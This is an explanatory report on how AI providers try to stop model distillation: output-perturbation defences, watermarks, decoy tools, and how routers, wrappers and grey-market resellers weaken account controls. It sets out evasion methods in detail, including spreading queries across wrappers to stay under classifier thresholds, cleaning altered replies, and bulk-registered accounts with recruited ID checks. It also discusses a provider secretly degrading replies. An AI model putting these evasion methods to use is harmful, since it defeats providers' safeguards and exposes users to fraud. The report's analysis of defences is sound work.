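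The teacher then draws its next token from an adjusted distribution:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1/Z) × exp( log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_T)/τ + λ × Δ̂(· | x₁:ₜ) )

θ_T is the teacher's weights, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength parameter λ sets how much the scores count. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher is about to start a new step in a solution and has three candidate words. The scores below are invented, and τ is 1.

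| Candidate | Score Δ̂ | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.05 | At λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | −5 | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| "Next" | +5 | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| "Maybe" | +20 | 5% | 14% | 31% |

Across ten positions like this one in a reply, the chance that "Maybe" appeared at least once would rise from 40% at λ = 0 to 97% at λ = 0.1. The tilt matters much less where the teacher gives one word nearly all the probability. If "Then" had a probability of 99.9% at λ = 0 and "Maybe" had 0.1%, "Then" would still have almost 99% at λ = 0.1.

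Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with making the teacher's outputs more random. A teacher that scored 72% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, produced a student that scored up to 52%. Extra randomness lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4% and left the student at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, but the student's score fell to as low as 40%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider doesn't need to know which family the extractor is using.

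Accuracy doesn't measure everything customers would lose, though. Savani and colleagues print a reply from a setting where the teacher still got 82% of answers right. It correctly works out how much money a girl called Betty needs for a wallet, then twice calls her "Stingy Betty". At a setting with 71% accuracy, a reply to a question about a painter's sales opens by repeating "fiber" and refusing to help with "painting charges", then solves the problem. Few businesses would pay for either reply, but a grader that checks only the final answer would mark both correct.

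### What DistillGuard found

Jiang compared nine simpler defences in DistillGuard, the study that trained a student on 10,000 replies. Three used a second model to paraphrase the replies, each at a different strength. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the replies with deliberately wrong answers. The other three removed the working or cut replies off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. Jiang applied each defence to the same stored replies, so differences between students didn't come from variation in what the teacher originally wrote.

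Jiang used two measures, one for the student and one for paying customers:

DE = defended student's score / undefended student's score

DC = 1 − (defended teacher's score / undefended teacher's score)

DE stands for distillation effectiveness and DC for distillation cost. A provider wants both to be low. The table gives the student's scores on competition mathematics, programming and conversation, with the average DC across the three tests.

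| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 0.070 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 0.311 |
| Replies cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 0.046 |

Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. Removing the working protected the teacher substantially on the mathematics test, but none of the other 26 combinations of defence and test did. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. With 500 mathematics problems, the standard error of the difference between two students' scores is about three percentage points, and the programming test has only 164 problems.

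The wrong answers did more harm to customers than to the student. When 30% of replies were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5%, while the student lost 1.2 points. Paraphrasing sometimes broke working code without making the student worse. Jiang argues that a student learns the same thing from a paraphrase that is correct and keeps the original meaning. To hinder the student, a provider therefore has to remove accuracy or information that customers pay for.

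The one success is hard to interpret because removing the working from finished replies also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Removing the working shouldn't change the final answer, so the stripping step probably lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student's poor score partly reflects training on broken answers, and a provider that removed the working cleanly might see a smaller effect.

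DE also has a weakness, because it compares the defended student only with the undefended one and ignores how well the student performed before training. Suppose the student started at 62% and ordinary distillation raised it to 67.8%. A defence that removed half of that gain would leave the student at 64.9%, for a DE of 0.96, which looks like failure. Jiang's student was already capable, so the teacher may have had little left to teach it. The extractor in these tests was also the simplest possible, sending each prompt once and training on the responses.

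### The same defence against a better extractor

DistillGuard left out antidistillation sampling, which Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested in June 2026. They used the original study's models, a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student from Meta. Their 5,231 school mathematics problems came from the public GSM8K collection. They focused on settings in which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, compared with about 90% when it wrote normally.

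Their verdict on the defence changed with the extractor's query budget and with what the interface allowed.

| Extractor | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| One query per problem, replies used as they are | Accuracy falls by about 40% at the strongest setting, to below its level before distillation |
| One query per problem, repetitive passages deleted | Accuracy stays above its level before distillation at every setting |
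| Twice as many queries as problems, same cleaning | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| Up to four times as many queries, same cleaning, and control over the reply's first word | Almost full recovery at every setting |

Controlling the first word, a form of prefill, added about five percentage points. The defence does the most damage when the teacher is unsure how to continue, and an ordinary opening makes the rest of the reply more predictable. The last row wouldn't apply to Anthropic's recent models, which don't allow prefill, but Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek still offers it.

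The defence still adds cost. At the earlier example's 5.5 cents per exchange, querying each of the 5,231 problems once costs $288, and querying each twice costs $575.

Honest customers would also pay more, because they have to ask again when a reply is wrong. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, attempts on average. The real number is higher because some problems take many attempts. Libon and colleagues gave the extractor as many queries as an honest customer would need to get a right answer to every problem. At the stronger settings, this alone almost restored the student's normal performance. So a provider that alters everyone's replies raises the price of a good answer as much for its customers as for the extractor.

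GSM8K comes with the right answers, so an extractor knows which replies to request again. Legal memos and business plans have no answer key, so the defence may last longer there. But an extractor can clean the replies without knowing the answers. When another model removed the odd words from the replies, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did, which removes most of the reason to use the defence.

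### Students that choose what to learn from

An extractor can get more from altered replies without sending more queries. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student model that estimated how much each reply would help it and gave the useful ones more weight. Against the best existing defences, its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was roughly 1.5 times that of a student that weighted all replies equally.

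Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game between the provider and the extractor. Let v be the value of a reply to the student. If the provider can depart from normal replies only to a limited extent, its best move is to multiply the probability of each reply by e^(−λv), making valuable replies rarer. The student's best answer is to multiply the weight of each reply by e^(ηv), where η measures how selective it is. Together these give

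normal probability × e^((η − λ)v)

If η equals λ, the two changes cancel, and the student in effect trains on what the teacher would have written without the defence. In practice the cancellation is imperfect, because the student has to estimate v and can't learn from replies the teacher never gave. If good replies have become rare, the extractor also needs more queries to collect enough of them, so the defence again ends up using more of the query budget.

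These defences also slow down the provider's own model. Allouah and colleagues put the overhead of the leading defence at about 2.9 times the teacher's normal running time on GSM8K. They propose a faster one, Product-of-Experts, at about 1.6 times. It makes the teacher avoid text to which it assigns a much higher probability than a proxy student does, because a student has the most to learn from such text. The leading defence's advantage over Product-of-Experts narrowed considerably once the student could choose its examples, and a model that graded the replies rated the reasoning from Product-of-Experts as better written. If a reply takes 2.9 times as long to produce, using the defence on all traffic adds 190% to the provider's computing, while using it on a suspicious 1% adds only 1.9%. This difference is a strong reason to alter replies only for suspected accounts.

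### Training that continues after distillation

Companies that build competitive models usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the damage from distillation defenses survives this step. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

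The student was worse immediately after distillation at all three strengths. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on normal replies, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage lasted at the strongest setting, but that setting made the teacher too bad for anyone to pay for. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

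Their explanation matches CNAS's account of how the training stages build on each other. A student model can learn enough approaches even from altered replies for reinforcement learning to strengthen the ones that work. Javaheri and colleagues similarly report that a weak model could rebuild usable reasoning traces from summaries.

This is probably the most serious result against altering replies, because earlier tests stopped at the point where the defence looked best. But the test used very small models, with a student of half a billion parameters, and mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A student learning to write persuasive reports would have no such checker, so the damage might be harder to repair.

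### Rewritten traces, planted knowledge and watermarks

Some methods alter a reply after the teacher has finished it. Ma and colleagues rewrite reasoning traces to make them less useful to a student. Another method, PART, removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait", according to Libon and colleagues. Because the rewriting happens at the end, a provider could combine it with antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning. Neither method's developers tested it against a student that picks its examples.

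Adding true but nearly useless information to replies wastes an extractor's queries and leaves the answers correct. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built collections of 1,500 topics for this purpose, such as obsolete medical theories. When someone's queries looked like extraction, their system added a sentence to the reply that mentioned one of these topics. An extractor that chose its next question from names in earlier replies would then ask about that topic, and the reply would mention more such topics. In tests with GPT-4.1 on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the student's agreement with the teacher by 6.2% on average, without lowering accuracy for legitimate users.

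The effect is small and depends on how the extractor picks its questions. Someone working through a fixed list would ignore the bait, and so would the people behind many of the campaigns that Anthropic described, which sent variations on a template. Dai and Dong allowed at most 2,000 queries, and 1,500 topics would have little effect on a campaign of 13 million queries. Their system also treats longer questions, words like "define" and "explain", and sustained use as signs of extraction. A medical student revising for an exam would fit that pattern and get correct answers with distracting references to old theories attached.

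Watermarks only help to detect copying, as Jiang notes. The provider makes some words slightly more common, in a pattern that only it knows, and checks whether a suspect model shows the same pattern. Suppose the pattern favours half of all words. Ordinary text would contain favoured words 50% of the time, and a model trained on the marked text might use them 52% of the time. In 1,000 words that difference would be weak evidence of copying, but in 10,000 words it is four standard deviations, which chance would produce only about once in 30,000 tests if the words were independent.

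A watermark could help a provider show that a model learned from its outputs, but not who collected them. Henderson and Lemley's point about public datasets applies here, since a developer's model could inherit a watermark from text that strangers had posted. In the earlier formula for deterrence, a watermark mainly raises p₁, the chance of tracing a campaign to a company, and doesn't affect p₂, the chance that a court or agency can reach that company.

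### Decoy tools and official advice

At least one company seems to have put altered material into a product. Libon and colleagues, relying on a blog post from March 2026, report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a feature that made the API add fake tool definitions to the instructions sent with each session. A student model trained on records of those sessions would presumably learn about tools that don't exist and might try to use them. A second feature summarised the model's reasoning between tool calls.

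Leaked code shows that Anthropic built the feature, but not how many sessions it affected or for how long. The decoys were meant for sessions in Anthropic's own command-line program, so an extractor that used the API through other software might never have received them. No published test shows how the decoys affect a student model. They also depended on secrecy, and once the code leaked, extractors knew what to look for. Customers also learned that their own sessions might have contained invented tools.

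The joint US advisory of September 2026 recommends altering replies to suspected distillers. Limiting the changes to suspects spares most customers, but the method can then be no better than the provider's detection. Extractors who avoid suspicion still get unaltered replies, and some honest customers may get altered ones because they look suspicious.

### Should customers know that their replies have changed?

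Three months before that advisory, Anthropic secretly altered Claude Fable 5's replies to suspected distillation requests. It then apologised and began openly sending such requests to an older model instead.

Bad data is usually harder to deal with than missing data. The case for altering replies secretly is that extractors who are unaware of the change may pay for the replies, store them and train on them, and discover the problem only when the student model performs badly.

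Secrecy also lets a provider flag accounts on weaker evidence, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*. Their method adds random noise to the scores that an API returns to suspected accounts, so a mistake leads to noisy scores rather than a ban. To reduce the variance of the noise to a tenth, an extractor has to send the same input at least ten times. If the provider gives each input its own fixed noise, repeating the input doesn't help at all.

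That argument accounts for the harm of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of 100 million requests are extraction, and a more aggressive detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of honest requests, ten times Anthropic's stated limit for its current classifier. It would alter the replies to 99,000 extraction requests and 999,000 honest ones, so about ten of every eleven altered replies would go to honest users.

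Those people wouldn't know to ask again or complain. A refusal is annoying, but a customer can see it and use another model. If the alteration made replies wrong ten percentage points more often, it would add about 100,000 wrong answers, some of them to coding or medical questions where a mistake does lasting damage.

Researchers who test models are especially likely to receive altered outputs, since a provider can easily mistake them for extractors. Suppose a model would score 80% on a safety test, but the provider alters the replies to half the questions, which lowers accuracy on those by 20 points. The researcher would measure 70% and unknowingly publish a wrong figure. Other researchers couldn't easily find the error by repeating the test, since the provider might flag them as well. Nobody outside the provider could then fully trust any measurement of the model, even one based on unaltered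 replies.

A provider that secretly degrades its outputs may not fool extractors for long. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to clearly show a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Extractors usually have such questions, unlike most ordinary customers, so they are more likely to notice the drop.

A provider could reduce the deception by announcing that it alters some replies, without saying which ones. But this wouldn't help a wrongly suspected customer recognise a bad answer, and it would give everyone else a reason to doubt good ones. Anthropic's present approach is to answer suspected requests with a weaker model and tell the customer. Extractors learn that the reply came from a different model, but they still don't get the newest model's reply. A wrongly suspected customer gets a usable answer and knows which model it came from.

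## How do wrappers, translation layers and routers weaken these controls?

Wrappers and routers weaken account controls because the provider checks, limits and bans the intermediary's account instead of the end user's. Translation layers make a ban less disruptive because the same program can quickly move to another account or provider. All of these tools have ordinary uses, and most of their users probably never train a model.

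### What each company sees

For example, a lawyer in Madrid might use a wrapper, in this case a contract-drafting product built on Claude. The product's maker buys access through a router, which sends this particular request to Amazon's cloud, where Claude runs.

| Company | Whose account it sees | Where the request seems to come from | What text it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | The lawyer's | Her office in Madrid | Her question |
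| Router | The wrapper's | The wrapper's server | Her question and the wrapper's own instructions |
| Amazon | The router's | The router's server | The same text |
| Anthropic | Possibly nobody's | Possibly unknown | Possibly nothing |

CNAS explains that commercial routers can present their own credentials and network address to the company that runs the model. When a customer reaches Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it.

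The lawyer's identity is lost at the first step, so Amazon learns nothing about her however thoroughly it verifies the router. Her location is lost too, so a regional ban that relies on network addresses checks a server's location instead of hers. If she were in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, Amazon would receive the same request. Details of her device and software are also lost, because the wrapper's server writes a new request.

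Encryption protects each connection but doesn't hide the text from intermediaries. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay, its term for a third-party service that forwards requests, decrypts each request before sending it on, so it can read, change or keep the text. A wrapper's records contain prompts and replies, so anyone who obtains them gets training data without querying the provider.

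### How pooling hides an extractor

Suppose a wrapper sends 200,000 requests a day through one account, and an extractor wants 2,000 a day. As in the earlier example, the provider's classifier catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones.

| How the extractor sends 2,000 requests a day | Flags per account per day | Share of the account's requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
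| Through its own account | 1,800 | 90% |
| Through one wrapper | about 2,000 | 1% |
| Spread over 10 wrappers | about 380 | 0.19% |
| Spread over 100 wrappers | about 218 | 0.11% |
| Honest wrapper, no extraction | about 200 | 0.10% |

The extractor still multiplies an account's flags by ten if it uses a single wrapper, which a provider could notice. If it spreads its queries over 100 wrappers, it adds only 18 flags to each account's usual 200. The number of false flags would vary by about 14 from day to day by chance, so the provider couldn't reliably tell these wrappers from honest ones by counting flags. A provider that banned any account with a hundred flags, a rule that would usually be safe for individual customers, would close every wrapper of this size within a day.

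Pooling also makes a ban harder for the provider to justify, because closing the wrapper's account cuts off the lawyer and everyone else who uses the product. Quotas are weaker as well, because a wrapper with thousands of users needs limits far above those of a new individual account.

Intermediaries can't hide the prompt, though, since the model has to read it. CNAS makes this point even about resellers that disguise everything else. Screening individual requests and hiding the model's reasoning therefore still work through a wrapper. Altering outputs is a harder case, because if a provider alters replies to a whole account that looks suspicious, the lawyer gets altered replies too.

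### Why translation layers make bans cheaper

Providers use different formats for instructions, tools and token counts, so software written for one needs changes to work with another unless a translation layer converts between them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes One-API, an open-source program that converts several providers' interfaces to OpenAI's format, manages API keys, routes requests and retries the ones that fail. New API, a popular offshoot, has 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

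If a company has to spend a week rewriting its software after a ban, it loses 12% of a 60-day campaign. If a translation layer lets it switch in an hour, it loses less than 0.1%. Honest businesses also have a good reason to use a translation layer, because it lets them switch quickly when their provider has an outage.

The software can't supply another copy of the teacher model, so an extractor that wants Claude's particular way of using tools still needs another route to Claude. An extractor that only wants a strong teacher can switch to a competing model, but the data will be different, and Nathan Lambert found that the effect of changing teachers is hard to predict.

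Anthropic ties encrypted reasoning to the account that created it, which also discourages switching between accounts. A proxy network loses the earlier reasoning whenever it moves a conversation to an unlinked account, while a wrapper that sends everything through one account is unaffected. This friction is useful because it burdens a scattered network much more than an ordinary business.

Some people run the routing software themselves, using open-source tools such as LiteLLM. Someone who does this with their own API keys still appears to each provider under their own account. The anonymity comes from bought credentials or a reseller, and CNAS accepts that such tools don't automatically hide anyone's identity. I therefore think CNAS overstates what the software does when it calls the attribution problem "absolute" in these cases because no outside company holds records that could identify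 the user. CNAS is right that regulating the software would be futile, since anyone can install another copy.

### How routers and clouds divide the evidence

Routers spread requests across companies to save money or avoid delays, so no single company sees a whole extraction campaign. Suppose three companies each investigate a prompt template after seeing 10,000 variations of it. If a campaign of 27,000 variations is divided evenly among them, each company sees only 9,000 and none of them investigates.

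Anthropic said that the proxy networks behind the campaigns it exposed split their traffic between its own API and third-party clouds, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

A router's records show which customer sent each request, so they could be used to link requests from the same customer. CNAS says routers have no obligation to share those records and little incentive to look for extraction, because they earn more by processing more requests. But CNAS also argues that routers have a reason to cooperate, since they depend on access to American models. Both claims can be true if developers are willing to use that dependence as leverage. A router would probably investigate a customer if Anthropic threatened to end the router's access.

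Cloud companies have less at stake than the developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell many companies' models, including some from the Chinese developers that American providers accuse of extraction, so they don't need any one developer to stay ahead. Their privacy promises may also limit how they use customer data internally. CNAS adds that security, safety and sales teams can each hold part of the evidence without anyone combining it.

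OpenRouter, a large commercial router, offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This helps customers who want to follow the rules, but it doesn't stop an extractor, who can leave it off.

### OpenAI's letter to Congress

In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers", as The News reported. The employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically, according to Taipei Times (2026).

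The letter also accused Chinese companies of using networks of unauthorised resellers. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting reasoning and now combined generated training data, large-scale data cleaning and preference-based reinforcement learning. OpenAI called this a sign of "a maturing ecosystem".

OpenAI had a commercial interest in action against DeepSeek, and the passages these outlets quote don't include the number of accounts or requests involved. They are evidence that OpenAI believed extractors were using routers, but they don't show how much data the extractors obtained that way. OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek employees, so the routers hadn't hidden everything, but it could have missed other accounts that were better hidden.

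### Who else uses unofficial access?

Many users of unofficial access seem to be researchers who can't easily buy access from the provider. Zhang and colleagues examined code published with papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language-model APIs. Of these, 21 used what they call a "shadow API", a reseller that gets around regional restrictions and doesn't disclose how it obtains access. They then searched other projects for the resellers' web addresses and identified 17 services used in 187 papers.

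Most of the papers came from places such as China, where some providers restrict access. High prices and payment difficulties are other reasons to use a reseller. Buying access this way may break a provider's terms, but testing a model for a paper is not extraction, and neither is getting cheap help with code. A provider that counts all reseller traffic as extraction will overestimate the problem, but one that ignores this traffic will miss the extractors who use resellers.

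### Do intermediaries deliver the real model?

An intermediary can make extraction less effective by sending replies from a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints at three resellers by comparing patterns in their replies with those of known models, and 11 failed. The method wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models in a controlled test, so errors alone probably don't explain the result. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers.

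Results varied just as widely across ten commercial gateways, which offer several companies' models through one interface. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise models from their answers. It identified 97% of replies from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below 90% at five of them.

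Lin and colleagues also ran 25-turn conversations and checked whether the model could recall facts from earlier turns. GPT-4o passed the check at turn 24 in all five runs through the official API, but in only one of five through the worst gateway. The gateway may have deleted earlier messages or switched models. Either would be a serious problem for an extractor collecting long records of an agent at work.

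Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the official models could answer and cheaper models often couldn't. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than official prices gave noticeably different results from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged official prices or more, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, the verdict on whether results differed noticeably had changed for 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model, so a relay that passes one check may fail another a few weeks later.

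A relay can also mix real and substitute replies. In simulations, Wu and colleagues always detected the substitution when a quarter of the replies attributed to Opus 5 came from the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. They detected it only 4% of the time when a quarter of the replies attributed to GPT-6 Astra came from its cheaper relative, GPT-6 Luna.

If a relay charges half the official price but substitutes 60% of the replies, each genuine reply costs 1.25 times the official price, and the extractor still has to work out which replies are genuine. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API. At $5 per million tokens, the extra tokens would add 2 to 30 cents to an exchange that costs 5.5 cents in the worked example. Wu and colleagues could confirm from account balances that one relay charged for them.

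Routers also expose customers to security risks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a study of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies, but they didn't test long sessions in which an agent runs tools.

None of the samples represents the whole market. Wu and colleagues, for example, left out services that had no English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, so they probably missed many resellers that serve China. A well-funded extractor may also avoid the worst services by testing them first or running its own accounts.

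### Should intermediaries have to know their customers?

If intermediaries checked their customers' identities, providers could regain some of the control they lose. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to put foreign routers on its Entity List if they lack adequate customer checks and have carried extraction traffic. A listing might not stop American companies from serving these routers, or extractors themselves, through an API. Providers could act sooner by making customer checks a condition of access for any business that passes on requests from others.

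Checking everyone would burden a two-person start-up much more than a large router, so it could push customers towards the biggest intermediaries. Exempting small users would help, but an extractor could then split its queries across many accounts. Suppose a router checks only customers who send more than 500 requests a day. MiniMax's campaign, at 217,000 a day, would need about 430 accounts to stay below the limit. At $50 each, these would cost about $22,000, or 3% of the $715,000 query bill.

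The worst intermediaries would probably ignore the duty. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services they identified, and four of the services had already closed. The duty would mainly help separate businesses that can account for their traffic from those that can't. A provider could then give the first group high limits and treat the second with more suspicion.

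### Identifiers for end users

An intermediary could instead attach a code to each request that identifies the end user without naming them. In the pooling example, the provider would see that one code accounted for 1,800 of the wrapper's 2,000 flags, and could ask the wrapper to remove only that user, so the lawyer would keep access. This seems the best remedy for honest wrappers because it makes bans more precise and costs little to run.

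Using codes to tell an intermediary's customers apart depends on the intermediary's honesty. A reseller could give an extractor a new code for every request, and the traffic would seem to come from thousands of occasional users. To detect this, the provider would need to check a sample of codes against the intermediary's customer records, which brings back the need for identity checks.

The codes also create a privacy problem. If the lawyer's code never changes, the provider can connect all her questions, including confidential details about clients. If each wrapper used its own codes, providers couldn't follow her from one product to another, but they couldn't follow an extractor either. A code calculated from her email address would work across products, but anyone with a list of email addresses could run the same calculation and identify her.

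### Sharing signs of extraction

CNAS wants developers, clouds and American routers to share signs of extraction through an industry forum. It suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, which already lets its members share some information. Routers would have to take part for this to work well, because they can link requests that went to different hosts. CNAS noted in June 2026 that xAI, a major American developer, wasn't a member of the forum.

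One legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing customers' messages and records. The Act has an exception for protecting a provider's rights or property, but CNAS says it is unclear how the exception applies to sharing across an industry. CNAS wants official guidance that would allow companies to share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, but not the prompts themselves. On antitrust law, CNAS cites a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise concerns.

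The comparison with cyber threats is limited because a malicious program is usually harmful wherever it turns up, but the same set of prompts could come from an extractor or a safety researcher. If companies shared lists of banned customers, one company's mistake could cut a researcher off from every major model. Developers also have a commercial reason to be suspicious of routers, which make it easy for customers to move to a cheaper competitor. It would be safer to share the evidence and have each company investigate before it bans anyone, although this would give extractors more time.

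## Who resells restricted access, and how do extractors use it?

Resellers of American models in China work largely in the open. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to models such as Claude. Feldman reports that resellers advertise on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. Nobody seems to have a reliable count. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands but doesn't explain how anyone arrived at it.

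Resellers usually sell access through accounts that someone else opened. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps. Account merchants register accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers and payment cards supplied by other businesses. A transfer station buys these accounts, forwards customers' requests through them and replaces the ones that get banned. Some of its customers are resellers themselves, who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on Taobao. When a provider bans one transfer station, another can buy from the same account merchants and serve the same customers.

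Identity checks have added a step to this chain. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that agents now recruit people in lower-income countries to complete such checks in person. She has no price for a verified Claude account, but cites an earlier black market where iris scans for the Worldcoin identity project sold for under $30. If an identity for Claude cost $30 and the account yielded 667 exchanges, the average in Anthropic's February disclosure, the identity would add 4.5 cents to the cost of each exchange. That would almost double the worked example's cost of 5.5 cents per exchange.

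### Why resold access can cost less than the official price

Transfer stations usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens that would cost $1 from the provider, according to Qian, which is a discount of 86% at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, lists 49 resellers and finds median discounts of 94 to 98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $61, so $1 would buy about $55 of usage if the reseller delivered it. Lenhard gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but the 0.13 appears to be the price in yuan of each dollar of credit.

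At Qian's price, the $880,000 query bill in the worked example falls to about $126,000. A company that gets around a regional ban through a reseller may therefore pay much less than a lawful customer, even though the ban should make access more expensive.

Subscriptions explain part of the discount. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes resellers that pool subscriptions and divide the unused capacity among dozens of customers. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API. A reseller that used all of it would pay 10% of the API price and could profitably sell at 14%. If the provider banned the account halfway through the month, the reseller's cost would rise to 20% of the API price, and it would lose money selling at 14%.

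In other cases, someone else pays for the access. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised Lenhard's findings, lists free trials, companies' unprotected support chatbots, stolen credit cards and reversed card payments as sources of cheap access. Anthropic also blames stolen API keys. IBTimes UK notes that the people who discussed card fraud online offered no evidence of how common it is. According to DT Next, more respectable resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon.

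Resellers may also earn money from their customers' conversations. Qian argues that many of them sell cheap access mainly to attract customers, so that they can sell the customers' prompts and the model's replies as training data. IBTimes UK notes that she treats the systematic collection and sale of these records as unconfirmed. If resellers do sell the records, they could sell access at a loss and still make a profit.

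Substituting a cheaper model also lowers a reseller's costs. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity test, and another three gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. All 24 endpoints belonged to just three resellers and offered GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* wrongly says that the researchers audited 17 services, which is the number they identified. It also says that people who order Claude Opus may get a weaker Claude model or a Chinese one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Claude, but the claim is plausible because Wu and colleagues found differences at resellers that offered Claude Opus 5.

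A buyer may not be able to tell by testing whether a reseller is supplying the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a dishonest seller can recognise test questions and answer those with the real model. But a dishonest reseller can still be cheaper than official access. If it charges 14% of the official price and substitutes 60% of the replies, each genuine reply costs about 35% of the official price.

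### How ordinary customers pay for extraction and hide it

Most customers of a transfer station want help with their work. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are customers of a market that would exist without them, and she criticises the White House and Anthropic for describing proxy networks as something that a few of these laboratories designed for extraction.

An extractor that buys access through a reseller shares the fixed costs with the other customers. Suppose a reseller spends $50,000 a month to keep 1,000 accounts open, and extraction makes up a tenth of its traffic. If all customers pay in proportion to their use, the extractor contributes $5,000 a month instead of the $50,000 it would spend to maintain the accounts alone. It also benefits from the reseller's experience in replacing banned accounts.

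Resellers' other traffic can hide extraction, and some of it is just as heavy and repetitive. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Chinese studio that ran a network of dating apps on Claude, with AI characters posing as real people. The studio got access through resellers and generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. MiniMax's extraction campaign would have averaged 217,000 a day if it lasted 60 days. Both kinds of traffic would involve large groups of accounts that send similar prompts and share infrastructure, so a provider has to look at the content to tell fraud from extraction.

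A single account can serve many people. Anthropic first noticed one account because of a grant application for virus research, then traced it to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

### Anthropic's February 2026 account

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said it was highly confident that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were behind the 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

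| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and censored versions of political answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that operate a computer | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
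| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

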